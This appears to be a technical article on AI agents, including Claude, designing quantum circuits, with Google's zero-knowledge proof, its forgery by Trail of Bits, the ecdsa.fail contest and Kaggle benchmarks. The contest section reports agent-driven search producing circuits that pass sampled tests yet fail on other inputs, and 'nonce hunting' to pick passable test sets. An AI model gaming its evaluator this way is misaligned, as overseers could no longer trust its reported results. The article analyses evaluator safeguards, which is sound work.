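In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that breaking the 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum would take no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They supported the estimate with sampled testing and did not publish the circuits. A superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes. In earlier estimates, the attack required nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

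Google withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Such a proof shows that someone has an input for which a known program gives a stated result, without revealing the input. Here the program was the kickmix simulator with its 9,024 tests, and the secret input was the circuit. The public could see only the circuit's hash and upper limits on its size.

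The proof covers a single point addition. One circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffolis, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. The full algorithm needs 28 additions, each with table lookups that take about 197,000 Toffolis. The total is about 81 million Toffolis with the first circuit and 64 million with the second, both within the announced limits.

The test program had bugs. In April, the security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), presented a forged proof of a point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffolis. The circuit actually contained about six million Toffolis, which the program failed to count, and it relied on irreversible operations that no quantum circuit can perform. The forgery passed every check because hashing and statistics don't protect against a faulty simulator. Google has fixed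 the program, and Trail of Bits consider Google's scientific claims unaffected.

### The ecdsa.fail contest

Google's program also made an open contest possible. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how the blockchain company Eigen Labs invited the public in late May 2026 to improve a point-addition circuit. The score was the number of qubits times the average number of Toffolis executed per run, an average because some Toffolis run only after certain measurement results. An evaluator based on Google's program checked each entry on 9,024 inputs, and every accepted improvement became public so that others could build on it. In eight weeks, more than 100 participants and their coding agents produced over 400 accepted improvements. Most participants had no background in quantum computing, according to Khattar and colleagues.

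| Circuit | Qubits | Toffolis | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer qubits (upper limits) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates (upper limits) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Contest's best after that date | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

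The contest circuits add a point known in advance, which is easier than adding one that a quantum register selects from a table, as Google's circuits do. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the contest designs to select points the same way. The later design then needs 1,338 qubits and 1.13 million Toffolis, compared with limits of 1,441 qubits and 2.30 million Toffolis for Google's low-gate circuit, including its lookups. So the contest roughly halved the Toffoli count, unless Google's circuit uses far fewer Toffolis than its published limit.

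Agents did most of the programming, testing and fine-tuning, while people chose the directions and decided when to abandon one. The method behind the largest savings came from human researchers. A paper applying it to point addition appeared a few days after the contest opened, and Long and colleagues found no sign in the contest's records that an agent had independently thought of using it this way. Agents then quickly implemented the published method and improved on it. One participant instead trained a smaller model on examples of good subcircuits, but its performance levelled off, and neither a larger model nor reinforcement learning helped.

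### Circuits that pass and still fail

The contest also became the main example for critics of sampled testing. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) argue that a search favors solutions that exploit any flaw in its evaluator, so the evaluator should check every solution exactly.

The best circuit of 26 July passed all 9,024 official tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. At that rate, 9,024 tests should produce about 17 failures, and the chance of no failures is about one in 34 million. Participants could change which tests a circuit faced by adding NOT gates that cancelled out. These gates encoded a 48-bit number, so each circuit had about 280 trillion possible sets of tests. Long and colleagues call the search for a set that the circuit passes "nonce hunting".

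Someone using that method could expect to find a passing set of tests for a circuit with a failure rate of up to about 0.37%, so the guarantee of a failure rate below 1% held. But treating the result as 9,024 ordinary random tests with no failures would have put the failure rate below 0.033%, about a sixth of the true figure.

Long and colleagues measured how much the designs gained from being allowed to fail on some inputs. They fixed three designs, then ran them on 100,000 newly generated inputs. The July design failed 215 times and the later one 39 times. The third, a more cautious version of the later design with wider registers and more steps, never failed. It used 54 more qubits and 11% more Toffolis than the later design, which raised the product of the two by 16%. Tolerating failures therefore accounts for only a small part of the contest's gains.

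A circuit can pass 100,000 random tests and still fail on unusual inputs. Long and colleagues chose two pairs of points for which the later design and its cautious version both returned the right coordinates but left the wrong sign in about half of the runs. After they repaired this defect, the new circuit passed another 100,000 random tests. Yet a version with a smaller lookup table failed in all 48 runs on six other pairs, which they had constructed to strain the arithmetic. A reference circuit with more careful arithmetic needs 5.2 million Toffolis, almost four times as many as the repaired one, and even it has no proof of correctness for every input.

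### Safeguards and the Kaggle competition

Crichigno and Flammia validate the evaluator before any agent starts searching. It has to solve a case with a known answer, reject a set of deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. They then freeze it, and any later change cancels all the scores.

These checks exposed mistakes in two of their first evaluators. One left terms out of an energy formula. The other compared a circuit's output phases but not its final bit values, so a circuit could have skipped uncomputation and passed using half the resources.

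Checking a circuit exactly requires either an algebraic shortcut or few enough inputs to test them all. Crichigno and Flammia test circuits of up to eight qubits on every input bit string, of which there are at most 256. A point addition acts on two 256-bit coordinates, so it has too many inputs to test them all.

In October 2026, Khattar and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with $150,000 in prizes and three benchmarks.

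| Benchmark | Size | Tests | Score to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root, for simulating electric repulsion | Baseline of 260 qubits and 7,735 Toffolis | All 3.1 million inputs, 64 times each | Qubits × Toffolis |
| Reed–Solomon decoder, for an optimization algorithm | Baseline of 1,893 qubits and 5.7 million Toffolis | 102,400 random inputs | Qubits² × Toffolis × failure penalty |
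| Data lookup for the 76-orbital FeMoco model | At most 128 qubits per lookup circuit | Every table address, 64 times each | Qubits × Toffolis × a factor for the number of repetitions |

The baseline circuit for the inverse square root has 260 qubits, but it can still be tested on every input because only 22 of them hold the input. Repeated runs are necessary because measurement results are random. If a single ancilla still holds 1 when the circuit resets it, the chance that 64 runs all miss the error is 2^(−64).

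For the decoder, the evaluator draws inputs with the probabilities they have in the actual algorithm. It allows failures but raises the score based on the upper bound that the tests establish for the failure rate. The increase is 6% for a bound of 0.01% and 94% for a bound of 1%. Even a decoder that never fails has its score raised by about 19%, because passing all 102,400 tests can't establish a bound below 0.087%.

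The organizers also combine each circuit's hash with a secret value, or salt, before generating the tests. Participants can't run the tests in advance, which rules out nonce hunting, and anyone can repeat them once the organizers publish the salt. None of this would catch a bug like the ones Trail of Bits exploited. For the longer term, Khattar and colleagues suggest that participants submit each circuit with a machine-checked proof written in a proof assistant such as Lean. A proof could cover every input, as well as circuits outside the kickmix class.

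The paper that launched the competition doesn't include any entrants' results. Google's researchers report that their own agents improved significantly on the baselines. They have published only hashes of their best solutions, which will let them prove later that they had them, and they plan to release the solutions when the competition ends. They also say that all three benchmarks can be improved beyond any circuit reported so far, including those in another paper, which covers many of the same problems and appeared while they were finishing their own.

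## How Claude searched for circuits and what it found on eight tasks

Gu and colleagues used a language model, Claude Mythos 5, to redesign entire circuits, with an evaluator of the same general kind as Google's. The eight tasks came from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Claude had no list of permitted rewrites, so it could change the algorithm, the way the circuit represents its data or the way it clears temporary values, as long as the new circuit passed the tests. Gu and colleagues credit recent human progress on such circuits to coordinated changes of these three kinds, which an optimizer limited to exact rewrites can hardly make.

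### The search loop

The search starts from a handwritten specification in plain language and a blank program. Gu and colleagues built it on OpenEvolve, open-source software that keeps a collection of candidate programs and repeatedly asks a language model to improve them. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. A new Claude session starts with the task and material from earlier rounds.
2. Claude proposes architectures, meaning overall plans for the circuit. A plan covers which algorithm to use, which values to store and how to clear them afterwards.
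3. It writes a Python program that generates the gates. While doing so, it can run tests, consult a classical reference (an ordinary program that computes the right answers) and delegate parts of the work to subagents.
4. The evaluator tests the circuit on sampled inputs and returns the errors it found and the Toffoli–qubit product.
5. The framework selects candidates for the next round. It pursues several approaches at once, so the search doesn't depend on the first plan that works.

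A new session has no memory of the previous one, so progress carries over only through the material that the framework passes on.

The score is the number of Toffolis multiplied by the number of qubits, so Claude can use it to judge whether reducing one is worth increasing the other. Halving the number of Toffolis lowers the score unless the number of qubits at least doubles. Removing 10% of the Toffolis while adding 10% more qubits lowers it by only 1%.

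### Inside one session

Monit Sharma and Hoong Chuin Lau of Singapore Management University applied this workflow to a finance problem with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their paper, *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), describes one session in enough detail to show what happens between the specification and the finished circuit.

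One of the tasks is to compute the payout of an autocallable, a contract that in this case depends on the prices of three assets over 20 dates. It pays out early if all three are at least 10% above their starting prices on one of five call dates. If that never happens and any asset has fallen by more than 30% along the way, the holder can lose money at the end. A quantum computer could estimate the average payout with quadratically fewer runs than random simulation, but each run has to compute the payout for a superposition of price paths.

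The reference circuit keeps a running logarithm of each asset's price and updates it at every date. These updates take about 84% of its Toffolis. The best circuit from the search avoids most of them. Each random price movement in the model comes from a grid of 32 equally spaced values, numbered 0 to 31, so the logarithm of an asset's price relative to its start is a weighted sum:

Cᵢ(t) = t·dᵢ + bᵢ₀K₀ + bᵢ₁K₁ + bᵢ₂K₂

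Here i is the asset and t is the date. Three random factors drive the prices, and each K is the running total of the grid numbers drawn for one of them. The b's and d's are constants. The circuit stores only the three K's and a few counters that record past events. No K can exceed 20 × 31 = 620, so ten qubits are enough for each. To compare a price with a threshold, the circuit builds the weighted sum temporarily and then clears it.

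It also replaces the weights with ratios of whole numbers. One ratio should be √3, but the circuit uses 7150/4128, which is about 0.00002 too large. Altogether, the circuit needs 55% fewer Toffolis and 7% fewer qubits than the reference, which lowers the product of the two counts by a factor of 2.39.

In the session that Sharma and Lau describe in most detail, Claude worked on the same contract with different price volatilities and correlations. In an earlier session, it had proposed three architectures but written no circuits. Claude took one of these, which combined whole-number weights with lookup tables, and wrote a circuit, a program to choose the weights and an emulator of the circuit's arithmetic.

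The first attempts failed their tests. The program that chose the weights had a bug that let it place a threshold between two price states with the same value in the circuit, which no comparison can tell apart. Claude fixed the bug and chose the weights again, which changed one of them from 1,993 to 11,932. The final circuit used 13,661 Toffolis and 524 qubits, and the product of these two numbers was lower than the reference's by a factor of 1.31. No person repaired the code, and the session was limited to 90 minutes and 100 turns.

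In this version of the workflow, the Python program runs once and outputs a fixed list of gates. It can use loops and calculate constants, but it has no access to the values in the quantum registers.

### What people contributed

In the Harvard and Anthropic study, the researchers chose the tasks, wrote the specifications and supplied the evaluator. Antipov (2026), in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, reports that the researchers did not intervene in ordinary rounds but sometimes asked Claude, which tended to prefer familiar approaches, to widen its search. The search for the elliptic-curve circuit took about 53 hours.

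Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own", which is fair for the work done after the researchers had set the task. But in setting it, they decided how accurate the answer had to be, how often the circuit could fail and which resources counted towards the score. A prompt to think more broadly is also a contribution, even if it contains no technical idea, because someone has to notice that the search has become too narrow.

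An agent may also get ideas from the files it can read. Sharma and Lau ran a second search for a contract called a target accrual redemption forward, or TARF, which makes up to 26 payments and ends early once the holder's gains reach a cap. Here too, the circuit can keep a sum of grid numbers instead of a price. In four of the design sessions, Claude read a file that already contained this identity, so we can't tell from the search whether Claude would have found it unaided. In another search, for a circuit used to solve linear equations, the instructions that produced the best result included handwritten hints. Sharma and Lau report both facts and limit their claims accordingly.

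Claude's classical reference program in the Harvard and Anthropic study raises a similar issue, because any program that computes the right answers contains a method for computing them. Turning that method into a reversible circuit with few qubits is still a substantial design problem. For the Reed–Solomon decoder, Claude also chose a different classical algorithm from the one in the published circuit.

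### Seven clear improvements and one new trade-off

Both the Toffoli count and the qubit count fell in seven of the eight tasks. The exception is modular inversion, the most resource-intensive step in adding points on an elliptic curve. Modular inversion finds the number that, when multiplied by a given number, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by a prime. For the prime 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. For this task, Claude found a new architecture that offers different combinations of gates and qubits. Anthropic's summary describes the designs as improving on the best published circuits and doesn't single out modular inversion, so a reader could easily think both counts fell in all eight tasks.

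Four of the results show how much the reported factors differ in meaning:

| Task | What the circuit does | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian function | Computes a bell curve in fixed-point arithmetic | Improvement by a factor of 39 |
| HHL rotation | Computes a rotation angle for an algorithm that solves linear equations | Improvement by a factor of 32 |
| Reed–Solomon decoder | Corrects errors in a codeword as part of an optimization algorithm | About 12 times fewer gates in the most expensive part |
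| Elliptic-curve point addition | Adds two points, which requires modular inversion | One version has 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier circuit but 12% more qubits |

The decoder's factor covers only part of a circuit, and the point-addition factor compares gate counts with those of a baseline designed to save qubits. Neither factor can therefore be ranked against the first two.

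The HHL algorithm, named after its inventors Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, splits a system of linear equations into components, each with its own number λ, called an eigenvalue, and divides each component by its λ. Because a quantum circuit can't directly divide an amplitude by a number held in a register, it computes an angle whose sine is proportional to 1/λ and rotates an extra qubit by that angle. The reciprocal and the inverse sine both need reversible arithmetic, and λ may be in a superposition of many values.

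A common way to compute such functions is to divide the input range into intervals and use a different polynomial on each. The designer then chooses the number of intervals, the degree of the polynomials and how many bits to keep after each step. These choices interact, so there is far more to adjust than in an adder, where the output is either right or wrong.

The score depends particularly strongly on the number of bits. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes roughly n² Toffolis and a number of qubits proportional to n, so halving n divides the Toffoli count by four, the qubit count by two, and their product by eight. A baseline with more precision than the task requires can therefore make the improvement look much larger. This example only illustrates the effect and does not explain how Claude achieved its factor of 39.

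The largest factors also come from a different kind of target than those on which AlphaTensor-Quantum only matched human designers. Adders have one obvious specification, and people had been refining them for two decades. A circuit that computes one function at one precision has probably had much less attention, and its published version may have come from a general method that nobody tuned for that case.

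### How much the baseline matters

Sharma and Lau's TARF circuits show how strongly a factor depends on the choice of baseline. Their first version computed prices directly. They then built a better baseline, which looks up each payment in a table, and compared that with the circuit from the search.

| TARF circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Toffoli–qubit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes prices directly | 3,334,652 | 653 | 2.18 billion |
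| Reference with lookup tables | 28,428 | 384 | 10.9 million |
| Best circuit from the search | 8,381 | 269 | 2.25 million |

The last circuit improves on the reference by a factor of 4.84 and on the first version by a factor of about 966. Sharma and Lau report the smaller figure as the search's improvement. If they had kept the first version as the reference, the reported improvement would have been about 200 times as large for the same circuit.

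The baselines for Claude's eight tasks were the best published circuits, which is the right standard for claiming a record. But the effort behind those circuits may vary widely. One may be the result of years of competition, while another may come from a resource estimate that only needed a workable design. A factor of 39 therefore doesn't measure how much better Claude is than a skilled designer with the same evaluator and a few weeks to work on the problem.

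The baselines may also have been designed to minimize a different measure, such as the number of qubits alone. This matters little for the seven tasks in which Claude's circuits used both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits, because those circuits score better however the two counts are weighted. They could still be worse on measures that the score leaves out, such as the number of steps when gates run in parallel.

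In the eighth task, the comparison does depend on the metric. According to *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), one of Claude's point-addition circuits uses 4,006,673 Toffolis and 935 qubits, a product of about 3.75 billion. The product of the published limits for Google's low-qubit circuit is 3.17 billion, and the contest's best circuits have products below 1.6 billion. These comparisons are rough because the evaluators differ. Still, Claude's circuit is attractive because it fits on fewer than 1,000 logical qubits, not because it has the lowest product. The study's public code repository accordingly gives no single baseline or improvement factor for this task.

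### Paying less by allowing failures

Some of the savings may also come from a looser requirement for correctness. The point-addition evaluator runs 100,000 random tests and accepts a circuit that fails up to 20 of them, or 0.02%. The decoder fails on about one run in 10,000, which its task also permits. If the published baseline has to work for every input, part of the improvement comes from solving an easier problem.

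The savings from allowing some chance of failure vary by circuit. In the ecdsa.fail contest, a more cautious version of one design raised the Toffoli–qubit product by only 16%. The decoder saves more, because it reserves 19 qubits for values that would need hundreds in the worst case. A human designer could have made the same kind of saving, so the fairest comparison would be with a baseline redesigned for the same failure rate.

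Sharma and Lau's autocallable circuit makes a similar saving. It starts checking whether the first asset has fallen by 30% only on the 12th of the 20 dates. An earlier fall is so rare for this asset, the least volatile of the three, that skipping the earlier checks hardly affects the average payout. Sharma and Lau tested the circuit on 900 price paths chosen to lie close to a decision threshold. It missed the required accuracy on 241 of them, compared with 52 for the reference. They calculate a failure rate of about 6 in 100 million on paths drawn with their actual probabilities, far below the permitted one in 100,000. The circuit is therefore well suited to estimating an average, but a poor choice for computing the payout of one unusual path.

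### From a component to a whole application

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the best score depends on the hardware and the application. Their counts don't include error correction, scheduling or the difficulty of connecting distant qubits.

The improvements also apply to components, so the gain for a whole algorithm depends on the component's share of its Toffoli gates. If a function accounts for 80% of the gates and a new circuit computes it with 39 times fewer, the other 20% remains and the total falls by a factor of about 4.5. If the function accounts for only 20%, the total falls by less than a quarter. Anthropic's suggestion that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than expected is therefore plausible only for applications in which these components account for most of the Toffoli gates.

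### Testing the method on other problems

Sharma and Lau's work is useful independent evidence because it used other tasks and another model, though it didn't repeat any of the original searches under the same conditions. It shows that the workflow can produce better circuits outside the eight original tasks. The gains over references the two researchers had already worked on ranged from 1.31 to 4.84, much smaller than 32 or 39.

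They also tested how well a design transfers by changing the volatilities and correlations in the autocallable, which removed the convenient ratios between the weights. A general version of the best circuit now needed 81,552 Toffolis and 640 qubits, and the product of the two was 5.58 times higher than for the reference it had previously beaten. Three new design sessions produced two circuits that beat the reference by factors of 1.35 and 1.31. A circuit tuned to one set of numbers may therefore need a new search when those numbers change. This matters less for a fixed target, such as a standard elliptic curve, than for financial contracts, whose parameters change all the time.

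Sharma and Lau also tested whether simple tuning could produce the same savings. They used a program that made no calls to a language model and filled in a fixed circuit template in six ways, varying the number of bits and the accuracy of a table.

| Autocallable circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Toffoli–qubit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 16,810 | 556 | 9.3 million |
| Best of six template settings | 19,074 | 610 | 11.6 million |
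| Best circuit from the search | 7,551 | 518 | 3.9 million |

Tuning the template didn't even match the reference, which suggests that the saving came from storing different quantities and not just from choosing better precision. But this control is weak because the template had only six settings, AI had helped to write it, and no human expert or specialized optimizer worked on the problem with an equal budget. Sharma and Lau don't claim that language-model search is better than other methods, and they say that testing this would take repeated runs with matched budgets. Their TARF search produced six programs, but all six descend from one design, so they count as one success.

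Sharma and Lau went beyond random tests and proved that their best autocallable circuit carries out its specified integer arithmetic correctly for every input and every measurement result. Between dates, the circuit stores only the three sums and a few counters. This compact storage, which also saved gates, let them split the circuit between dates and check each piece separately. Apart from some adders, which they checked algebraically, the pieces have few enough possible inputs for a computer to try them all.

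The proof relies on the researchers' own checking software, and the integer arithmetic it covers doesn't match the financial contract exactly. As a separate check, the researchers ran the circuits on Google's simulator. The resource counts matched, and a million runs per circuit showed no faults in phases, preserved inputs or cleared qubits. The simulator also detected all five errors that the researchers had deliberately put into each circuit.

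Outsiders can examine Claude's original circuits in a similar way. The public repository contains the task specifications, reference functions, circuits and evaluators, and they can start rerunning the tests on an ordinary computer. Repeating the search is harder. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners at its release. Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use, has the same base model with stricter safeguards, so an outside group could use it for a fairly close replication.

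## Two circuits Claude redesigned: a Reed–Solomon decoder and elliptic-curve addition

The Reed–Solomon decoder and elliptic-curve addition are examples of changing a circuit's algorithm. Published circuits for both tasks use versions of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. It takes eight divisions for 55 and 34 but only one for 55 and 11. An ordinary program stops when it is done. A quantum circuit whose input is a superposition of both pairs needs the gates for all eight divisions, and must prevent the last seven from changing the result for the second pair.

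### What the decoder has to compute

The decoder is the most resource-intensive component of decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), an algorithm for optimization problems. The benchmark problem that Khattar and colleagues describe is to find a low-degree polynomial whose values at 4,095 given points fall into allowed sets as often as possible. DQI prepares a superposition of polynomials in which better ones tend to have larger amplitudes, so a measurement is likely to return a good one.

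To get there, the circuit first creates a superposition of error patterns. Each pattern has up to 35 nonzero values spread over the 4,095 positions. The circuit computes a short summary of each pattern, called its syndrome, and then has to erase the pattern itself, because leftover values would stop the amplitudes from interfering. It can do this only by working out the pattern again from the syndrome. Decoders for Reed–Solomon codes, which protect data on CDs and in QR codes, solve the same problem. (In the most efficient version of DQI, the circuit measures the error values away one at a time, and the decoder corrects the random signs that this leaves behind. For that, too, it needs to know the errors.)

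A small example shows how a syndrome encodes its errors. Take arithmetic modulo 7, with an error of 2 at the point 3 and an error of 1 at the point 2. The kth symbol of the syndrome is

2·3^k + 1·2^k (mod 7)

which gives 1, 1, 6, 3 for k = 1 to 4. From the third symbol on, each symbol is five times the previous one plus the one before that: 5·1 + 1 = 6, and 5·6 + 1 = 31, which leaves 3. This rule contains the positions of the errors, because 3 and 2 are the two solutions of t² = 5t + 1 modulo 7. Once the decoder has the rule, it can find the positions and then the error values.

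With w errors, the rule combines the last w symbols, and 2w symbols are enough to determine it. Google's benchmark allows 35 errors, so its syndromes have 70 symbols. Each symbol comes from a number system with 4,096 elements and takes 12 qubits, so each syndrome takes 840 qubits.

### Finding the rule with Euclid's algorithm

The published decoder finds the rule by applying the extended Euclidean algorithm to polynomials instead of whole numbers. It starts with z^70 and a polynomial whose coefficients are the syndrome symbols, and divides until the remainder has degree below 35. The extended version of the algorithm also records the multipliers that produce each remainder from the two starting polynomials, and these multipliers contain the rule.

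The work a division takes depends on the degrees of the two polynomials. Dividing a polynomial of degree 40 by one of degree 39 gives a quotient with up to two terms, while dividing it by one of degree 30 gives up to 11. With many syndromes in superposition, a new division would be starting for some while an old one was still running for others.

The circuit therefore breaks the divisions into 222 small steps of the same form. Five pointers record which coefficients each syndrome's calculation has reached, and every step uses these pointers to find the right coefficients and shift them into place. The pointers are in superposition, so the circuit needs gates for every place they could point to.

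In Google's version of this decoder, these steps account for most of the 5.7 million Toffolis. Testing all 4,095 positions for errors takes about 1.4 million, at 351 per position. That leaves about 4.3 million for running the 222 steps forwards and backwards, or roughly 9,700 per step in each direction.

### Switching to Berlekamp–Massey

Claude replaced Euclid's algorithm with Berlekamp–Massey, a decoding algorithm from the 1960s that finds the same rule by reading the syndrome one symbol at a time. Each round has three parts:

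1. Predict the next symbol with the current rule.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual symbol.
3. Correct the rule by adding a suitable multiple of an earlier rule.

In the example, the first two symbols are both 1, so the simplest rule is to repeat the last symbol. This rule predicts 1 for the third symbol, which is actually 6. The algorithm uses the difference, 5, to correct the rule.

A syndrome of 70 symbols always takes 70 rounds, whatever the errors are. If a prediction is right, the difference is 0 and the correction adds nothing, so the circuit doesn't need a separate branch for that case. One decision, whether to lengthen the rule, still depends on the data, but the circuit no longer needs pointers to track each division's progress.

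In the part of the decoder that used the most Toffoli gates, the switch and some further changes reduced the count from about 5.1 million to about 440,000, the roughly twelvefold reduction that Antipov reports. Both algorithms were well known, and engineers have long chosen between them for ordinary Reed–Solomon decoders. The difference matters much less there because a classical program can stop early and overwrite old values. Claude recognized that Berlekamp–Massey suits a reversible circuit better and worked out an efficient version.

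### Nineteen qubits for the exceptional case

Running Berlekamp–Massey backwards requires extra storage, because some intermediate values can't be recovered from the result. Reserving space for all of them would take hundreds of qubits. Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that a typical run needs to save at most one exceptional value, so the circuit reserves only 19 qubits. About one run in 10,000 needs more than that and fails.

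A rough calculation makes both numbers plausible. For most syndromes the rule gets longer every second round, but this pattern breaks if a prediction is right by chance, which has a probability of one in 4,096 for a random symbol. If these coincidences are the exceptional values, recording one would take 12 qubits for a symbol and seven for the round number, or 19 in total. The average error pattern in Google's benchmark has 31 errors, so the rule settles after 62 rounds. Two or more coincidences would then occur in about one run in 9,000, which is close to the reported failure rate.

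At a failure rate of one in 10,000, 403 million simulations would contain about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 1%. The 102,400 runs in Google's benchmark would contain far fewer. The measured rate applies only to the mix of error patterns simulated, because patterns with fewer errors settle earlier and have fewer chances to go wrong.

DQI tolerates such failures well because an ordinary computer can easily count how many points a proposed polynomial gets right. A failed decoding lowers the chance that a run produces a good answer, but a bad answer won't be mistaken for a good one.

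### Why adding points requires a division

Modular inversion raises the same difficulty in the arithmetic used to break elliptic-curve signatures. The curve behind Bitcoin consists of the points that satisfy y² = x³ + 7 modulo a 256-bit prime. Modulo 11, for example, (2, 2) and (7, 3) are points on this curve. To add them, take the slope of the line that connects them:

(3 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 1/5

Dividing by 5 means multiplying by its inverse, which modulo 11 is 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 = 4 × 11 + 1. The slope is therefore 9, and the sum has the coordinates

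x = 9² − 2 − 7 = 72 ≡ 6

y = 9 × (2 − 6) − 2 = −38 ≡ 6

The point (6, 6) is again on the curve, since 6² and 6³ + 7 both leave 3 when divided by 11.

Apart from the inverse, the calculation needs only a few multiplications and subtractions. For 256-bit numbers, formulas in *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key* (2023) give about 150,000 Toffolis for a modular multiplication and 1.7 million for an inversion.

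### Inversion with a fixed number of rounds

Euclid's algorithm can find inverses too, but *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) explains that the number of divisions, and the circuit for each one, would depend on the input. Circuit designers therefore turned to Kaliski's algorithm, a variant that only halves, subtracts and swaps. Each round follows one of four cases, and a quantum circuit has to include all four in every round, each with its own control.

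The number of rounds still varies between inputs. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) describes the usual solution of always running the maximum of 2n rounds for n-bit numbers, or 512 for 256 bits. A flag switches off the remaining rounds once the calculation is finished, and a counter records how many were active. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) includes a step-by-step example of another design with idle rounds, where the calculation finishes in step 31 and the later rows are marked "Terminated".

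Reversibility also requires extra qubits. The circuit in *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) adds a qubit in every round and keeps it to undo the round later. At 256 bits, these added qubits alone total 512, as many as are needed to store both coordinates of a point.

### Divsteps, round by round

Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published the divsteps algorithm in 2019 for ordinary cryptographic software, which should take the same time for every input so that attackers can't learn about a secret number by timing the calculation. A quantum circuit also needs a fixed sequence of operations, so divsteps looks like a natural choice.

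The algorithm works on two whole numbers, f and g, and a small counter, δ. To find the inverse of 5 modulo 11, it starts with f = 11, g = 5 and δ = 1. Each round takes one of three branches:

- **Swap**, if g is odd and δ is positive: f becomes g, g becomes (g − f)/2, and δ becomes 1 − δ.
- **Add**, if g is odd and δ is zero or negative: g becomes (g + f)/2, and δ goes up by 1.
- **Halve**, if g is even: g becomes g/2, and δ goes up by 1.

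The right-hand sides use the old values. Two more numbers, v and r, start at 0 and 1 and go through the same changes as f and g, but modulo 11, where halving a number means multiplying it by 6. As a result, f ≡ 5v and g ≡ 5r (mod 11) at every step.

| Round | Branch | δ | f | g | v | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap | 0 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Add | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
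| 3 | Swap | 0 | 1 | −2 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | Halve | 1 | 1 | −1 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Swap | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Add | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Swap | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At the end, f is −1 and v is 2, so 5 × 2 ≡ −1. The inverse of 5 is therefore −2, which is 9 modulo 11, as in the slope calculation above.

Divsteps have two advantages for a circuit. The choice of branch depends only on the last bit of g and the sign of δ, so the circuit never has to compare two 256-bit numbers. And once g reaches 0, further rounds halve 0 and leave f and v unchanged, so the circuit needs no flag to switch them off.

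### Why each branch leaves something to store

The trouble starts when the circuit has to undo its work. After round 1 of the example, δ is 0, f is 5 and g is −3. Three different states lead there:

- a swap from δ = 1, f = 11 and g = 5
- an add from δ = −1, f = 5 and g = −11
- a halve from δ = −1, f = 5 and g = −6

From δ, f and g alone, the circuit can't tell which one it came from, so it can't run the round backwards.

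The obvious remedy is to record which branch the circuit takes in every round. Each round has three possible branches, so three rounds have 27 possible histories, which fit into five qubits. At that rate, a complete record of the 533 rounds in Claude's circuit would take about 890 qubits. The two 256-bit numbers the circuit works on would bring the total to about 1,400.

The record can share space with f and g, which shrink over the rounds, but this doesn't help when the circuit uses the completed record to calculate with other full-length numbers. Gu and colleagues say divsteps were previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic.

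### Recovering branches from the numbers

Claude's idea was to work out past branches from the values still in the circuit instead of recording them all. A simplified version of divsteps shows how this can work. It treats v and r as ordinary whole numbers, without the modulus, and doubles v instead of halving r to avoid fractions. A swap then turns (v, r) into (2r, r − v), an add turns it into (2v, r + v), and a halve turns it into (2v, r).

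Starting from 0 and 1, v is always even and r is always odd. After a swap, v is twice the old r, so it is twice an odd number. After an add or a halve, it is twice the old v and therefore divisible by 4. In the example, v takes the values

2, 4, 6, 12, −2, −4, −30

The first, third, fifth and seventh values of v aren't divisible by 4, and swaps happen in exactly those rounds. The last two bits of v are therefore enough to detect a swap, so the circuit wouldn't have to record it.

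Claude's circuit doesn't use this simple test, which can't distinguish an add from a halve. The test also fails if v is stored modulo a prime, as is usual, because subtracting an odd prime changes whether a number is divisible by 4. Antipov reports that Claude's first recovery rules were also limited, working only on small examples. Claude then analyzed the problem mathematically, derived new algebraic relations and found a formula for recovering earlier steps. It tested the formula numerically and wrote a formal proof in Lean.

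Recovering a branch also takes gates, and some branches take more than others. According to 林, the circuit recovers the branches that need few gates and stores the ones that need many. A designer can choose how many to store. Storing more takes more qubits but fewer Toffolis, so the architecture produces a range of circuits. The one with the published figures has 935 qubits. If it holds two 256-bit numbers at its peak, 423 qubits are left for everything else, which is less than one qubit for each of the 533 rounds.

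For the decoder, Claude only had to pick a better algorithm from a textbook. The elliptic-curve redesign also used a well-known algorithm, by Bernstein and Yang, but that algorithm became useful here only with a new mathematical result about how to reverse it.

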